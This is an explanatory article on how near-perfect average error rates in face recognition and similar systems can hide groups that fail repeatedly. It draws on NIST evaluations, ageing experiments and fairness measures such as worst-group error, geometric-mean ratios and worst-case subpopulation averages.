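# How low average error rates conceal structured failure pockets in deployed AI systems

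## What a near-perfect error rate measures

The average error rate of an AI system is the number of errors it makes on a test divided by the number of test cases. Developers and buyers use it to compare systems, but it does not measure how the errors are distributed. A system that errs once in a thousand cases may do so evenly across all users, or it may make no errors for almost everyone and fail repeatedly for a few. A failure pocket is a describable group of people, inputs or conditions for which a system fails far more often than its average suggests.

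Face recognition offers unusually good evidence on the subject. Government evaluators have tested it for more than two decades on photographs of millions of people, and the best systems are now nearly perfect on good photographs. In some of these tests, so few errors remain that a person can examine each one.

### From a photograph to a list of candidates

Face recognition software does two related jobs. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, it decides whether two photographs, such as a traveller's live image and passport portrait, show the same person. In identification, or one-to-many search, it searches a database of enrolled photographs, the gallery, for the person shown in a single photograph, the probe. If the gallery contains a photo of that person, evaluators call that photo the "mate" and the search "mated".

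To run a search, the software first finds the face in the probe and aligns it. A neural network then converts the face into a feature vector (also called a template or embedding), a string of numbers that should be similar for two photographs of the same person and different for photographs of two people. Developers keep the contents of these vectors secret and use different lengths. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), found templates ranging from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes. The software scores the similarity between the probe's vector and those in the gallery, then sorts the results into a candidate list.

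In an example from the same report, Pat tops the list with a score of 3.142, followed by Bob with 2.998, Ben with 1.602 and Zeke with 0.707. The scores have no common unit. *Face Recognition: a solved problem?*, a talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother (2026), shows two algorithms that both find a strong match between the same two photographs, but one scores it 6803.72 and the other 0.4118.

The system's owner decides how to use the list. A detective with a crime scene photo may want the top 50 candidates, however low their scores, and will look at each of them. At an automatic gate, nobody reviews the candidates, so the owner sets a threshold, the score above which the system reports a match. A threshold of 3.0 leaves only Pat on the list. Bob falls short by 0.002, and if the probe was a photo of Bob, the system has missed him. NIST points out that a low score can come from two different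 faces or from a poor photograph of the same face.

### Four error rates and one threshold

Two of the standard error rates describe searches and two describe single comparisons.

- The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person, either above the threshold or, where there is none, within a set number of top candidates.
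- The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for a person who is not enrolled that return someone anyway.
- The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that score below the threshold.
- The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between photos of different people that score at or above it.

A hypothetical test of twenty searches shows how changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Ten probes show enrolled people, whose own gallery photos score 4.1, 3.9, 3.8, 3.6, 3.5, 3.4, 3.3, 3.1, 2.7 and 1.9. The other ten show people absent from the gallery, and the highest-scoring gallery photo in each of those searches scores 2.9, 2.6, 2.4, 2.2, 2.0, 1.7, 1.6, 1.5, 1.3 and 1.1.

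| Threshold | Enrolled people missed (FNIR) | Searches returning a stranger (FPIR) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 2.5 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

No threshold eliminates both kinds of error, because the two lowest genuine scores lie among the strangers' scores. A strict threshold also tends to miss the same people repeatedly. If the score of 1.9 belongs to someone whose gallery photo is fifteen years old, the system will probably miss that person next time as well.

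The false positive identification rate (FPIR) also depends on the size of the gallery. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, each with the same false match rate (FMR), then FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, which is close to N × FMR as long as that product is small. Apple gives a false match rate of about one in a million for Face ID. That is strict for unlocking one phone with one enrolled face, but at the same rate, a search of a gallery of 12 million would return about a dozen strangers. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) calculates that, with 12 million people enrolled, an algorithm that works by separate comparisons needs a false match rate of about one in five billion to limit false positives to one search in 400.

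### The NIST tests

NIST ran its tests for years as the Face Recognition Vendor Test. In 2023 it split the programme, and the recognition half became the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation. Developers submit compiled software that fits a prescribed interface, and NIST runs it without seeing how it works and without training or adjusting it. NIST keeps the photographs sealed, so developers cannot train or tune their software on them. This resembles ordinary use, since developers often have no access to their customers' photographs.

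The 2019 report covered 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university. Its main dataset held 26.6 million fairly well-controlled portraits of 12.3 million people, taken by law enforcement agencies. Its main finding, repeated in the 2021 update, was that with good portraits the most accurate algorithms fail to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of mated searches of a 12-million-person gallery. Error rates had fallen roughly a hundredfold since 2010, which NIST attributed to the industry's move to deep convolutional neural networks. Both editions trace the remaining errors largely to long-run ageing, facial injury and poor image quality, and reject the conclusion that face recognition is a solved problem.

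An error rate as low as 0.1% can depend heavily on what the evaluator counts. NIST used a fixed set of 154,549 mated searches, and the lowest miss rate in the report, 0.038% on a smaller gallery of 640,000 people, came to 58 misses. On inspection, the misses involved old photographs, bruised or bandaged faces, a second face (printed on a T-shirt, for instance), objects that were not faces, side views, and clerical errors in which a photo carried the wrong identity. NIST judged that the last three did not belong in a test of frontal portraits and recalculated the rates without the known cases. For one leading algorithm, NEC-2, the miss rate fell from 0.31% to 0.13% when the gallery held one recent photo per person, but only from 0.14% to 0.12% when it held several. The correction is fair for measuring how well the algorithm recognises frontal faces, but a working police database would still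 contain the mislabelled records, and searches for the people in them would still fail.

The headline figure also counts a search as a success whenever the right person comes first, however low the score, so it is relevant only when a human reviews the candidates. NIST noted that for at least 5% of images, the right person often comes first but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. In the 2021 update, Grother and colleagues set a strict threshold that let only one in a thousand searches for people who weren't enrolled return anybody. The two best algorithms at that setting missed between 3% and 5% of enrolled people, and all the other leading algorithms they compared missed more than 8%. These miss rates were at least thirty times the headline figure, with the same kind of software and mugshots.

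Later results mostly reach the public through vendors, who have an interest in how they present them. *FRVT 1:N Identification*, by the developer Neurotechnology, lists NIST's search results from March 2023, and the company's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026) gives the one-to-one results as of 19 October 2026. The table compares the best mugshot figures.

| Results from | Task | Limit on false positives | Best miss rate | Source |
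|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Search of 12 million, right person ranked first | None | 0.13% (corrected) | NIST |
| 2021 | Search of 12 million, with threshold | 1 in 1,000 searches | 3–5% | Grother and colleagues |
| March 2023 | Search of 12 million, right person ranked first | None | 0.10% | Neurotechnology |
| March 2023 | Search of 12 million, with threshold | 3 in 1,000 searches | 0.12% | Neurotechnology |
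| October 2026 | One-to-one comparison | 1 in 100,000 comparisons | 0.20% | Neurotechnology |

Better algorithms surely account for some of the drop from 3–5% to 0.12%, but the 2023 test also allowed three times as many false positives. In 2021, the miss rates of the two best algorithms stayed fairly flat until the false-positive limit tightened to about 1 in 400 searches, then climbed steeply. The 2023 limit of 3 in 1,000 is slightly looser than the point where that climb began.

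Press coverage can also make the denominator unclear. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that the company Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces. The percentage is actually a share of the searches run against a gallery of 12 million faces.

IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it ranked first in all of NIST's mugshot searches, including the one against 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors in matching visa photos to border photos by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. The announcement gives ranks and a relative improvement but no error rate. In one-to-one comparison of mugshots, the best miss rate fell only from 0.21% in March 2023 to 0.20% in October 2026, while the median developer's was 0.44%. When one of the two photos came from an unsupervised border kiosk, the best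 developer missed 3.34% at the same false match rate, about seventeen times the best mugshot miss rate, and the median developer missed 13.17%.

### What is left

In the June 2026 talk, Grother listed the remaining sources of error as very poor image quality, long-term ageing, children and injury. All but children were already on NIST's 2019 list. The mugshot results could not have revealed a problem with children because, according to Neurotechnology, the mugshot set in the one-to-one test contains only adults, all from the United States. A test can produce a very low error rate while containing no cases from a group on which the system does badly.

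Asked how accurate face recognition is, Grother gave a set of conditions in a talk. A search will succeed every time, Grother said, if the algorithm is a recent leading one, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the photo falls within the "capture envelope", the range of pose, lighting, resolution and other conditions in which the technology is expected to work. Grother left the permitted age of the photo as "X years" and added caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of each application. These conditions are more useful than a percentage to somebody deciding whether to rely on a system, because they show when to expect trouble.

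### Scattered errors and recurring ones

Each of those conditions defines a slice, which is any subset of test data whose members share a property, whether or not the system fails on it. All the kiosk photos form a slice, and so do all the searches with a gallery photo more than ten years old. A systematic failure recurs whenever the same conditions recur, unlike an error that occurs by chance.

Face recognition errors tend to be systematic because, as NIST observes, an installed algorithm normally stays fixed until somebody upgrades it. The same pair of photographs should therefore receive the same score each time. Grother's slides include two pictures of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match and two from 2024 and 2025 matched strongly. An agency still running one of the older algorithms could repeat the comparison indefinitely and fail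 each time. Random errors arise mainly when the photograph is taken, because somebody blinks or a shadow falls across the face, and a second photograph often fixes them.

The same average error rate can affect people very differently depending on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a system searches for each of 12 million enrolled people ten times a year and misses 0.1% of the searches, or 120,000. If the misses fall purely by chance, about 119,000 people are missed once during the year, about 540 are missed twice, and hardly anyone is missed three times. If the system instead always fails for one person in a thousand and never for anyone else, the average error rate is still 0.1%, but 12,000 people are missed all ten times. Trying again makes sense in the first case but is useless in the second, where the person needs a new enrolment photo, a better algorithm or some other way to prove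 who they are.

Real systems fall somewhere between the two, and who is harmed depends on the use. At a gate that admits registered travellers, a miss shuts out someone entitled to pass. On a watchlist, a miss lets through the person the operator wanted to stop, while a false match harms an innocent stranger, perhaps at every crossing if the stranger closely resembles someone on the list.

NIST staff could sort the misses they inspected into a handful of describable conditions, which is good evidence that many of the remaining errors are systematic. It is weaker evidence of how severe any failure pocket is, because the inspection covered only failures. If fifty misses involved injured faces, the system may have failed on fifty of sixty injured faces, which would be a severe pocket, or on fifty of 50,000, which would match the 0.1% average.

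## How an average hides a failing group, and which measures reveal it

An evaluator who knows how many attempts and failures each group had can use simple arithmetic to work out how a group's error rate relates to the average, and how high it can be while the average stays low.

### The average as a weighted sum

Suppose an evaluator divides the test cases into groups that do not overlap and that together cover the whole test. If w_g is group g's share of the cases and e_g is its error rate, the group contributes w_g × e_g to the average. The average error rate is the sum of these contributions:

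e = Σ w_g e_g

No group's contribution to the average error rate can be negative, so no single contribution can exceed the total. Therefore w_g e_g ≤ e, which means e_g ≤ e / w_g. A group reaches this limit when it accounts for every error. The table gives the limits for an average error rate of 0.1%.

| Group's share of cases | Highest possible error rate in the group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 1% |
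| 1% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 20% |
| 0.1% or less | 100% |

The larger a group is, the more tightly a low average limits its error rate. If a system misses 0.1% of all searches and half the searches are for women, it can miss at most 0.2% of the searches for women. But it could miss every search for a group that accounts for only one search in a thousand.

A hypothetical agency runs one million searches for enrolled people, and its system fails to find the person in 1,000 of them, an average miss rate of 0.1%. In 5,000 of the searches (0.5%), the person's only gallery photo is very old. The system fails in 15% of those searches, producing 750 of the 1,000 misses. The other 995,000 searches produce only 250 misses, a rate of about 0.025%. The average is therefore about four times the miss rate for nearly everyone and hides a rate 150 times higher than itself for people with old photos.

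### When the same people fail repeatedly

The 15% is itself an average. The system might miss each person with an old photo 15% of the time, or it might always miss 15% of them and never miss the rest. An evaluator can tell which is true only by searching for the same people more than once and measuring how often the system misses someone again on the next attempt. The average error rate is 0.1% in all four cases below.

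| How the errors arise | Chance that a missed person fails again |
|---|---|
| The system fails everybody once in a thousand tries, at random | 0.1% |
| It misses everyone with an old photo 15% of the time, at random | 11% |
| It always misses 15% of the people with old photos | 75% |
| It always fails one person in a thousand and never anyone else | 100% |

Statisticians describe this tendency with the correlation, ρ, between the outcomes of two attempts by the same person. If the average error rate is π, the chance of a second failure after a first is π + ρ(1 − π). Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, simulated biometric tests with correlations of up to 0.2. If the average error rate is 0.1% and the correlation is 0.2, a person who has just failed has about a 20% chance of failing again, which is 200 times the average.

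In an influential early study of differences between individuals, *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) analysed a NIST evaluation of speaker verification, in which software decides whether a recording comes from a particular person. They called most speakers sheep, meaning that they give the software no special trouble. Goats are hard for the software to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of the misses. Lambs are easy to imitate, so the software unusually often accepts other people's recordings as theirs. Wolves are good at passing for other people.

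To reduce the influence of telephones and recording conditions, the researchers used only female speakers, 30-second recordings and one type of microphone. They then tested the hypothesis that scores do not depend on the speaker. For the 39 women with at least five recordings each, two statistical tests easily rejected it at the 1% significance level. Tests for lambs and wolves, which used nearly 400,000 comparisons between different speakers, also rejected it.

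Doddington and colleagues also found that the most goat-like quarter of the speakers produced 75% of the misses. If each woman had the same number of recordings, the system missed that quarter nine times as often as the rest. But both figures rest on very few errors. The data contained only 535 comparisons of a speaker with her own voice model, and the researchers set the miss rate at 1%, which amounts to about five misses. Five misses can involve at most five of the 39 women, so they would look concentrated even if every woman were equally easy to recognise. The tests on the scores are better evidence that goats exist, because they use every recording and not only the failures.

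The researchers thought speakers were more likely to fall along a continuum than into distinct classes. They also warned that some of the differences might come from the phones rather than the speakers, since a speaker's identity may be correlated with the type of phone they use. In that case, a speaker the system often fails to recognize could become easy to recognize on a different phone.

Wittman, Davis and Flynn (2006), in *Empirical Studies of the Existence of the Biometric Menagerie*, applied the idea to face recognition. They found goats, lambs and wolves in one collection of photographs with one baseline algorithm, and called for tests on others. Changing supplier will help an agency's goats only if they are not also goats for the new algorithm. Teli, Beveridge and colleagues (2011), in *Biometric zoos*, developed a method for checking whether they are, and ran experiments on two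 algorithms from NIST's 2006 face recognition test. In iris recognition, *The Biometric Menagerie* (2012) found that the goats and wolves largely changed between systems and after the same system was recalibrated, although goats were the most consistent category. It is therefore safer to attribute repeated failure to the combination of person, photograph and algorithm than to a permanent trait of the person.

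### A different mix gives a different average

The shares in the weighted sum come from the test and may differ for the system's users. If the hypothetical agency stops renewing its photographs and the share of searches with very old photos rises from 0.5% to 5%, its average miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.77%, even though the software and its error rates on old and recent photos have not changed.

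In 2021, Grother and colleagues reported miss rates of about 0.1% for the best algorithms on mugshots, but often above 20% on kiosk photos, even for the more accurate algorithms. With miss rates of 0.1% and 20%, a system that received 5% of its search photos from kiosks and the rest from police studios would miss about 1.1% of enrolled people, eleven times the mugshot figure. The mix of people can matter as much as the mix of photos. Doddington and colleagues cite results from the 1997 speaker recognition evaluation in which different random selections of speakers changed the false alarm rate by a factor of nine at the same miss rate.

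In *Fisher-Glass Learning*, Mansouri (2026) measured how background affects small image classifiers that distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. The classifiers were right 92.0% of the time on photographs of waterbirds over water. Mansouri then cut out the birds and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Accuracy was 93.2% when the new background was also water, but only 40.6% when it was land. In a test using only these edited images, average accuracy would be 90.6% if 5% of the birds were over land and 66.9% if half were. The 90.6% average would largely hide the fact that the classifiers get most of the birds over land wrong.

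In a search, the people in the gallery also affect the result. NIST (2022) gives a formula for algorithms that search by making separate comparisons. Let FMR_ij be the rate at which a probe from group i falsely matches a gallery photo from group j, and let n_j be the number of people from group j in the gallery. As long as false matches are rare, the false positive identification rate for group i is approximately

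FPIR_i = Σ FMR_ij n_j

Suppose members of a group falsely match each other once in a million comparisons, and falsely match outsiders once in 100 million. A member who isn't enrolled is searched against a gallery of 100,000 people. The search returns a stranger about 1.1% of the time if 10,000 people in the gallery belong to the group, and about 5% of the time if 50,000 do. A developer could therefore measure every false match rate correctly and still mispredict the system's errors for a customer whose gallery has a different mix of people.

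### Better on average, worse for the group

An average can also improve while a group's results get worse. Suppose the agency installs an update that cuts the misses on recent photos from 250 to 50 but raises the misses on old photos from 750 to 900. Total misses fall from 1,000 to 950, and the average falls from 0.1% to 0.095%, but the miss rate for people with old photos rises from 15% to 18%.

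Searches for recent photos outnumber searches for old photos by 199 to 1, so a fall of only 0.005 percentage points in the miss rate for recent photos offsets a one-point rise for old photos in the average. But only 250 misses remain among the recent-photo searches, so eliminating all of them could offset at most a five-point rise for old photos, from 15% to 20%.

The average can hide much larger losses when a system is less accurate. If the system missed 1% of the searches with recent photos, it would make 9,950 misses, and reducing them by a tenth would offset a rise of nearly 20 percentage points in the small group's miss rate. Developers who compare versions by the average alone are therefore most likely to overlook a setback for a small group early on, when there are still many easy errors to remove.

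### Other summaries of the same errors

Several measures can distinguish the agency's system from one with the same number of errors spread evenly. The table shows their values for the true error rates, setting aside for now the problem of estimating those rates.

| Measure | Errors spread evenly | Errors concentrated on old photos |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Worst-group error | 0.1% | 15% |
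| Worst group divided by geometric mean, two groups | 1 | 24 |
| Worst group divided by geometric mean, ten groups | 1 | 315 |
| Mean error of the worst 1% of cases, ranked by expected error | 0.1% | 7.5% |

#### Worst-group error

Worst-group error is the error rate of the group on which the system does worst. It is easy to understand and gives small groups the same importance as large ones. To find a failure pocket with it, the evaluator must know which group each case belongs to and must have chosen groups that separate the failing cases from the rest. If the agency grouped its searches by age, sex and region of birth, and old photos were equally common in all those groups, each group's miss rate would be 0.1%, and so would the worst-group error. The failure pocket would stay hidden unless somebody recorded the age of the photos or used a method that finds pockets without group labels.

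A high worst-group error also does not show that better software could help. According to *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of medical prediction, the best performance any model could achieve can differ between groups. For example, a very old photograph may contain too little information about the person's present face, in which case the remedy is a new photograph. In the medical experiments, no training method designed to help the worst-off groups consistently did better than ordinary training on all the data.

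Estimation causes another difficulty. Evaluators observe noisy error rates from limited samples, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, because a group can come out on top partly through bad luck. The proof is short. Let Y_k be the measured error rate of group k and μ_k its true rate, and assume that each measurement is correct on average. The highest measurement is at least as large as the measurement for any particular group, including the group that is truly worst. Its expected value is therefore at least as large as the true worst rate:

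E[max Y_k] ≥ max μ_k

Measured differences between groups can be much larger than the true ones. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated a classifier with a true accuracy of 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 people. In such a test, the worst group typically appears to be about 65% accurate. In another simulation, they split 5,000 people equally into five to 150 groups and tested six common measures of disparity, including the gap between the best and worst groups. All six overstated the true differences, and the bias grew with the number of groups. An evaluator could therefore conclude that a model treats speakers of 40 languages less equally than people in 15 age bands merely because there are more languages.

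Lum and colleagues recommend measuring the variance of error rates across groups because its bias can be estimated and subtracted. Random error increases the variance, on average, by the mean of the groups' squared standard errors. Bootstrapping, the usual method of calculating uncertainty, repeatedly resamples the data, which adds random error a second time and requires a second correction. In 1,000 simulations where all 100 groups had equal accuracy, uncorrected 95% intervals for the variance never included the true value of zero. The doubly corrected intervals included it more than 99% of the time.

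The researchers also trained a model on US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and measured how often it correctly identified high earners of each race and age. The uncorrected analysis indicated clear differences between groups, but after the double correction the data were compatible with no difference. This does not prove the model worked equally well for everyone, because the smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data. The variance also does not identify which group is failing. An evaluator who wants that group's error rate can pick the apparent worst group using half of the data and measure its error on the other half. This removes the bias caused by the selection, although the group picked may not actually be the worst one.

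#### Ratios between groups

In its 2022 draft report IR 8429, NIST examined several measures for comparing error rates across demographic groups. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates (the Kth root of the product of K rates). The ratio is 1 when all groups have the same error rate.

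The choice of mean matters because one very high rate greatly raises the arithmetic mean. The agency's two groups have rates of 15% and 0.025%, so one fails about 600 times as often as the other. Their arithmetic mean is about 7.5%, so the worst rate is only about twice the mean. With K groups, the worst rate can never be more than K times the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the two rates is about 0.61%, and the worst rate is about 24 times as high.

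The result still depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. If the agency divides the people with recent photos into nine groups, each with a miss rate of 0.025%, the geometric mean falls to about 0.048% and the ratio rises to 315, even though nobody's chance of failure has changed. Ratios from studies that use different numbers of groups are therefore not directly comparable.

According to Biometric Update, most of the algorithms in NIST's 2022 results had false non-match ratios between 1 and 2, but the false match ratios ranged from just over 6 to more than 300. One Corsight AI algorithm had a ratio of 1.01 for false non-matches, almost perfect parity, but 20.63 for false matches. A vendor that quotes only one ratio can therefore give a very incomplete picture. The ratios also compare different groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the false match figures compare combinations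 of five regions, five age groups and two sexes, whereas the false non-match summary compares only regions of birth.

A ratio of error rates doesn't show how large the rates are. Suppose one algorithm has error rates of 0.001% and 0.1% for two groups, and another has rates of 2% and 3%. The first is far better for both groups, but its ratio of the higher rate to the geometric mean is 10, while the second's is only 1.2. Vemury and Howard (2022), in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates*, point out that an algorithm that declared every pair of faces a match would count as perfectly fair, because its false match rate would be 100% for everyone. They suggest plotting fairness against accuracy and discarding any algorithm that another one beats on both. Doing this for 127 algorithms from an earlier NIST report left nine to consider.

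Very low rates also cause practical problems, because if any group has no errors in the test, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined. A group of 4,000 searches with a true miss rate of 0.025% has about a 37% chance of producing no misses. Schuckers and colleagues substituted a small positive number for zero in their simulations, and the ratios became very unstable. They gave every group the same underlying false non-match rate of 2.5% and examined how much a group's measured rate could change when they resampled the same people. With 1,200 people in six groups and ten attempts each, the 95th percentile of the largest change was a factor of 2.5. With 400 people, it was 290.

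Vemury and Howard favour the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists often apply to incomes. It is based on the average difference in error rates between pairs of groups, relative to the mean. It remains defined when some groups have no errors, and it has an upper limit. Like the ratio, it stays the same if every group's error rate falls tenfold, and it does not identify the worst group. ISO/IEC (2024) included both measures in the international standard for testing biometric systems across demographic groups.

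#### The worst 1% of cases

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, offer a measure that does not require the evaluator to divide people into groups. The evaluator chooses attributes, Z, such as a person's age and the age of the photo, and a minimum share of cases, α. The expected error rate for each combination of attributes is μ(Z). The measure is the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of cases where it is highest. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value-at-risk.

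In the agency's example, the worst 1% is 10,000 searches. Half of them are the searches with old photos, which have an expected 750 misses. The other 5,000 have an expected miss rate of 0.025%, which adds about one more miss, so the mean error rate is about 7.5%. The mean is 15% for the worst 0.5%, about 1.5% for the worst 5%, and about 0.4% for the worst 20%. Whenever α is larger than the old-photo group's share of all searches, the mean includes other searches and understates the group's error rate.

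The ranking must use each case's expected error, not its actual outcome. The 10,000 worst searches by outcome would include all 1,000 misses and have an error rate of 10%, whether the misses came from a failure pocket or from chance. If Z contains nothing that predicts errors, every search has the same expected error rate, and the worst 1% looks no worse than the average of 0.1%. The agency would get this result if it left out the photo's age and recorded nothing related to it.

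The measure has an advantage over a fixed list of groups because it can detect combinations of attributes. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts the right dose of the blood thinner warfarin. Its errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than separate breakdowns by age and by race suggested. They propose choosing α based on the size of a small group that the evaluator wants to protect. For patients aged 50 or older, the least represented racial group made up 5% of the warfarin data.

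The evaluator cannot observe the expected error rate directly, because each search either succeeds or fails. The evaluator therefore trains a second model on one part of the test data to predict errors from Z, and uses another part to estimate the average error rate for the worst cases. Averaging the second model's predictions would carry its mistakes into the result, so Li and colleagues add a correction based on the difference between predicted and actual errors. In effect, the evaluator uses the second model to select the cases with the highest predicted error rates, then counts the errors that occurred among them. If these are the wrong cases, the estimate will tend to be too low, because no group of the same size has a higher expected error rate than the true worst cases.

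An evaluator who cannot choose a value of α can instead set a maximum acceptable error rate and find the smallest share of cases for which the worst-case average stays within that limit. If the hypothetical agency accepts an error rate of up to 1%, that share is about 7.7%. Every subpopulation at least that large, as defined by the chosen attributes, then has an average error rate of at most 1%. The agency has no such assurance about smaller groups, including the people with old photos, who make up only 0.5% of its searches.

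## Ageing and injury in face recognition tests

The hypothetical agency's failure pocket was people whose only gallery photo is very old, and NIST has measured a real counterpart in detail. NIST also lists facial injury among the remaining causes of error, but has published much less about it. One reason is probably that police photographs usually have a date but are much less likely to have a label for bruising. With dates, an evaluator can calculate the time between two photos for millions of searches at once.

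### How an old photo causes a miss

As a face changes, its feature vector becomes less like the one in the gallery, and the similarity score falls. But the system misses the person only if the score drops below the threshold or, when there is no threshold, if too many strangers score higher.

Suppose a person's score starts at 4.1 and falls by 0.1 a year. A system with a threshold of 3.0 will begin to miss that person after 11 years, and one with a threshold of 2.5 after 16, so the same amount of ageing can cause a miss in one system but not in another. Someone with a slightly blurred enrolment photo might start at 3.4 and fall below 3.0 after four years.

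Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) report in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* that a capable algorithm still gives a high score to two photos of an adult taken two years apart, but only a moderate score when they are 12 years apart. Faces usually age gradually, although drug use can speed up ageing. The researchers thought elective surgery might delay it, but knew of no formal measurement of the effect on face recognition.

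Many searches only narrowly succeed. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, estimated that for at least 10% of images, significant ageing or poor quality made correct matches too weak to tell from false ones. NIST (2019) gave a figure of 5%.

### NIST's ageing experiment

To measure the effect of time, NIST enrolled the earliest mugshot of each of 3.1 million adults and searched for them using mugshots taken up to 18 years later. The report's summary gives 10.3 million searches, while its tables give 10,951,064, covering about 2.85 million people. NIST grouped the searches by the time between the two photos and calculated a false negative identification rate (FNIR) for each group.

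The tables cover 104 algorithms. The rates below are for eight of them, with the threshold set so that one in 1,000 searches for people who aren't enrolled returns a stranger. The last column uses no threshold and shows how often the algorithm failed to rank the right person first.

| Algorithm | Up to 2 years | 2–4 years | 6–8 years | 10–12 years | 14–18 years | 14–18 years, no threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
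| NEC-3 | 0.56% | 0.76% | 1.05% | 1.37% | 2.09% | 0.73% |
| SenseTime-004 | 0.36% | 0.52% | 0.81% | 1.26% | 2.30% | 0.25% |
| SenseTime-005 | 0.36% | 0.59% | 1.28% | 2.40% | 4.93% | 0.28% |
| Paravision-007 | 0.57% | 0.94% | 2.06% | 3.57% | 6.52% | 0.30% |
| Microsoft-6 | 1.34% | 2.33% | 4.62% | 7.13% | 11.56% | 1.60% |
| Idemia-007 | 2.02% | 3.35% | 6.63% | 9.99% | 16.45% | 2.20% |
| Cogent-004 | 4.10% | 7.20% | 15.39% | 24.43% | 37.57% | 1.30% |
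| RealNetworks-004 | 14.84% | 23.77% | 42.49% | 59.24% | 75.34% | 27.85% |

Grother and colleagues concluded that the more accurate algorithms make fewer errors after 18 years than mid-ranked ones make after four. Cogent-004 ranked 54th in the 2–4 year band, close to the middle, and missed 7.2% of enrolled people. NEC-3 and SenseTime-004 missed just over 2% after 14–18 years. An agency with a mid-ranked algorithm could therefore gain more from replacing it than from renewing every photo.

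The researchers also observed that more accurate algorithms tend to be less sensitive to ageing. This is true in percentage points but not always in relative terms. Between the shortest and longest gaps, the miss rate of RealNetworks-004 rose by about 60 points, or fivefold, while Paravision-007's rose by only six points, or elevenfold. A very accurate algorithm may make few errors in total, but old photos may still account for a large share of them.

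The effect also depends heavily on whether the system uses a threshold. After 14–18 years, Cogent-004 still ranked the right person first in 98.7% of searches, so a detective reviewing candidates might hardly notice a problem. An automatic system using the threshold in the table would miss more than a third of the same people.

Three versions of SenseTime's algorithm show how an update can make recognition worse for people with old photos. Version 003, from December 2019, missed 0.46% of people after gaps of up to two years and 1.96% after 14–18 years. Version 004, from August 2020, lowered the short-gap rate to 0.36% but raised the long-gap rate to 2.30%. Version 005, from December 2020, kept the short-gap rate at 0.36% but missed 4.93% after 14–18 years, more than twice as many as either predecessor. Measured by how often the right person came first, with no score threshold, versions 004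 and 005 performed almost equally well on old photos. A customer who tested the update only on recent photos, or only without a threshold, would have missed the problem.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the bands contain different people and different photos. An older algorithm, SenseTime-002, failed to rank the right person first in 1.86% of searches after gaps of up to two years, but in only 0.59% after 14–18 years. Ageing does not make people look more like their old photos, so the bands must differ in some other way.

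The date of the later photo may be part of the explanation, because later photos may be better. NIST says the mugshots come from 2002 to 2017, so only photos from the last few years of the collection can be 14 or more years newer than the enrolled photo. (Those dates would limit the gap to less than 16 years, not 18.) Small differences between neighbouring bands are therefore weak evidence about ageing. The large increases at the strict threshold are much stronger evidence, because they occurred in nearly all the algorithms.

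### Ageing compared with a larger gallery

NIST also compared the effect of ageing with the effect of enrolling more people. For 49 algorithms, it plotted how the miss rate rose as the gallery grew from 640,000 to 12 million people, and how it rose as the gap between photos grew to as much as 18 years. The threshold allowed one false positive in every 100 searches. For every algorithm, ageing had a considerably larger effect than gallery size.

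A larger gallery does its harm mainly by forcing the owner to raise the threshold, whereas ageing lowers the person's own score directly.

NIST found that miss rates generally follow a power law, aN^b, where N is the number of people enrolled and b is often far below 1. If b were 0.1, for example, growing the gallery from 640,000 to 12 million would raise the miss rate by about a third. In the table above, miss rates at the longest gap were about 4 to 14 times those at the shortest.

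The power law breaks down at the stricter threshold of one false positive in 1,000 searches, where miss rates rise faster once the gallery exceeds three million people. NIST didn't know why, but suggested that large galleries contain more relatives of the people being searched for, including twins, which makes false positives harder to suppress. A more recent photo may therefore be less clearly better than a smaller gallery in systems that tolerate very few false positives.

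### A separate rate for each person

A miss rate for each time band cannot show whether everyone's score falls at a similar pace or a few people change much faster than the rest. Grother and colleagues did not estimate a rate of ageing, but pointed to methods from longitudinal research, which follows the same people over time.

In the 2026 talk, Grother explained one such method, mixed-effects regression, using iris recognition as the example. Applied to face similarity scores, the model is

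s_ij = (β₀ + b₀ᵢ) + (β₁ + b₁ᵢ) t_ij + ε_ij

Here s_ij is the score from comparison j for person i, and t_ij is the time since enrolment. The average starting score is β₀ and the average change per year is β₁. The terms b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are the differences between person i's starting score and yearly change and those averages. The last term, ε_ij, covers everything else, such as a shadow in one photo. The biometrics researchers Lacey Best-Rowden and Anil Jain have fitted models of this kind to face recognition scores.

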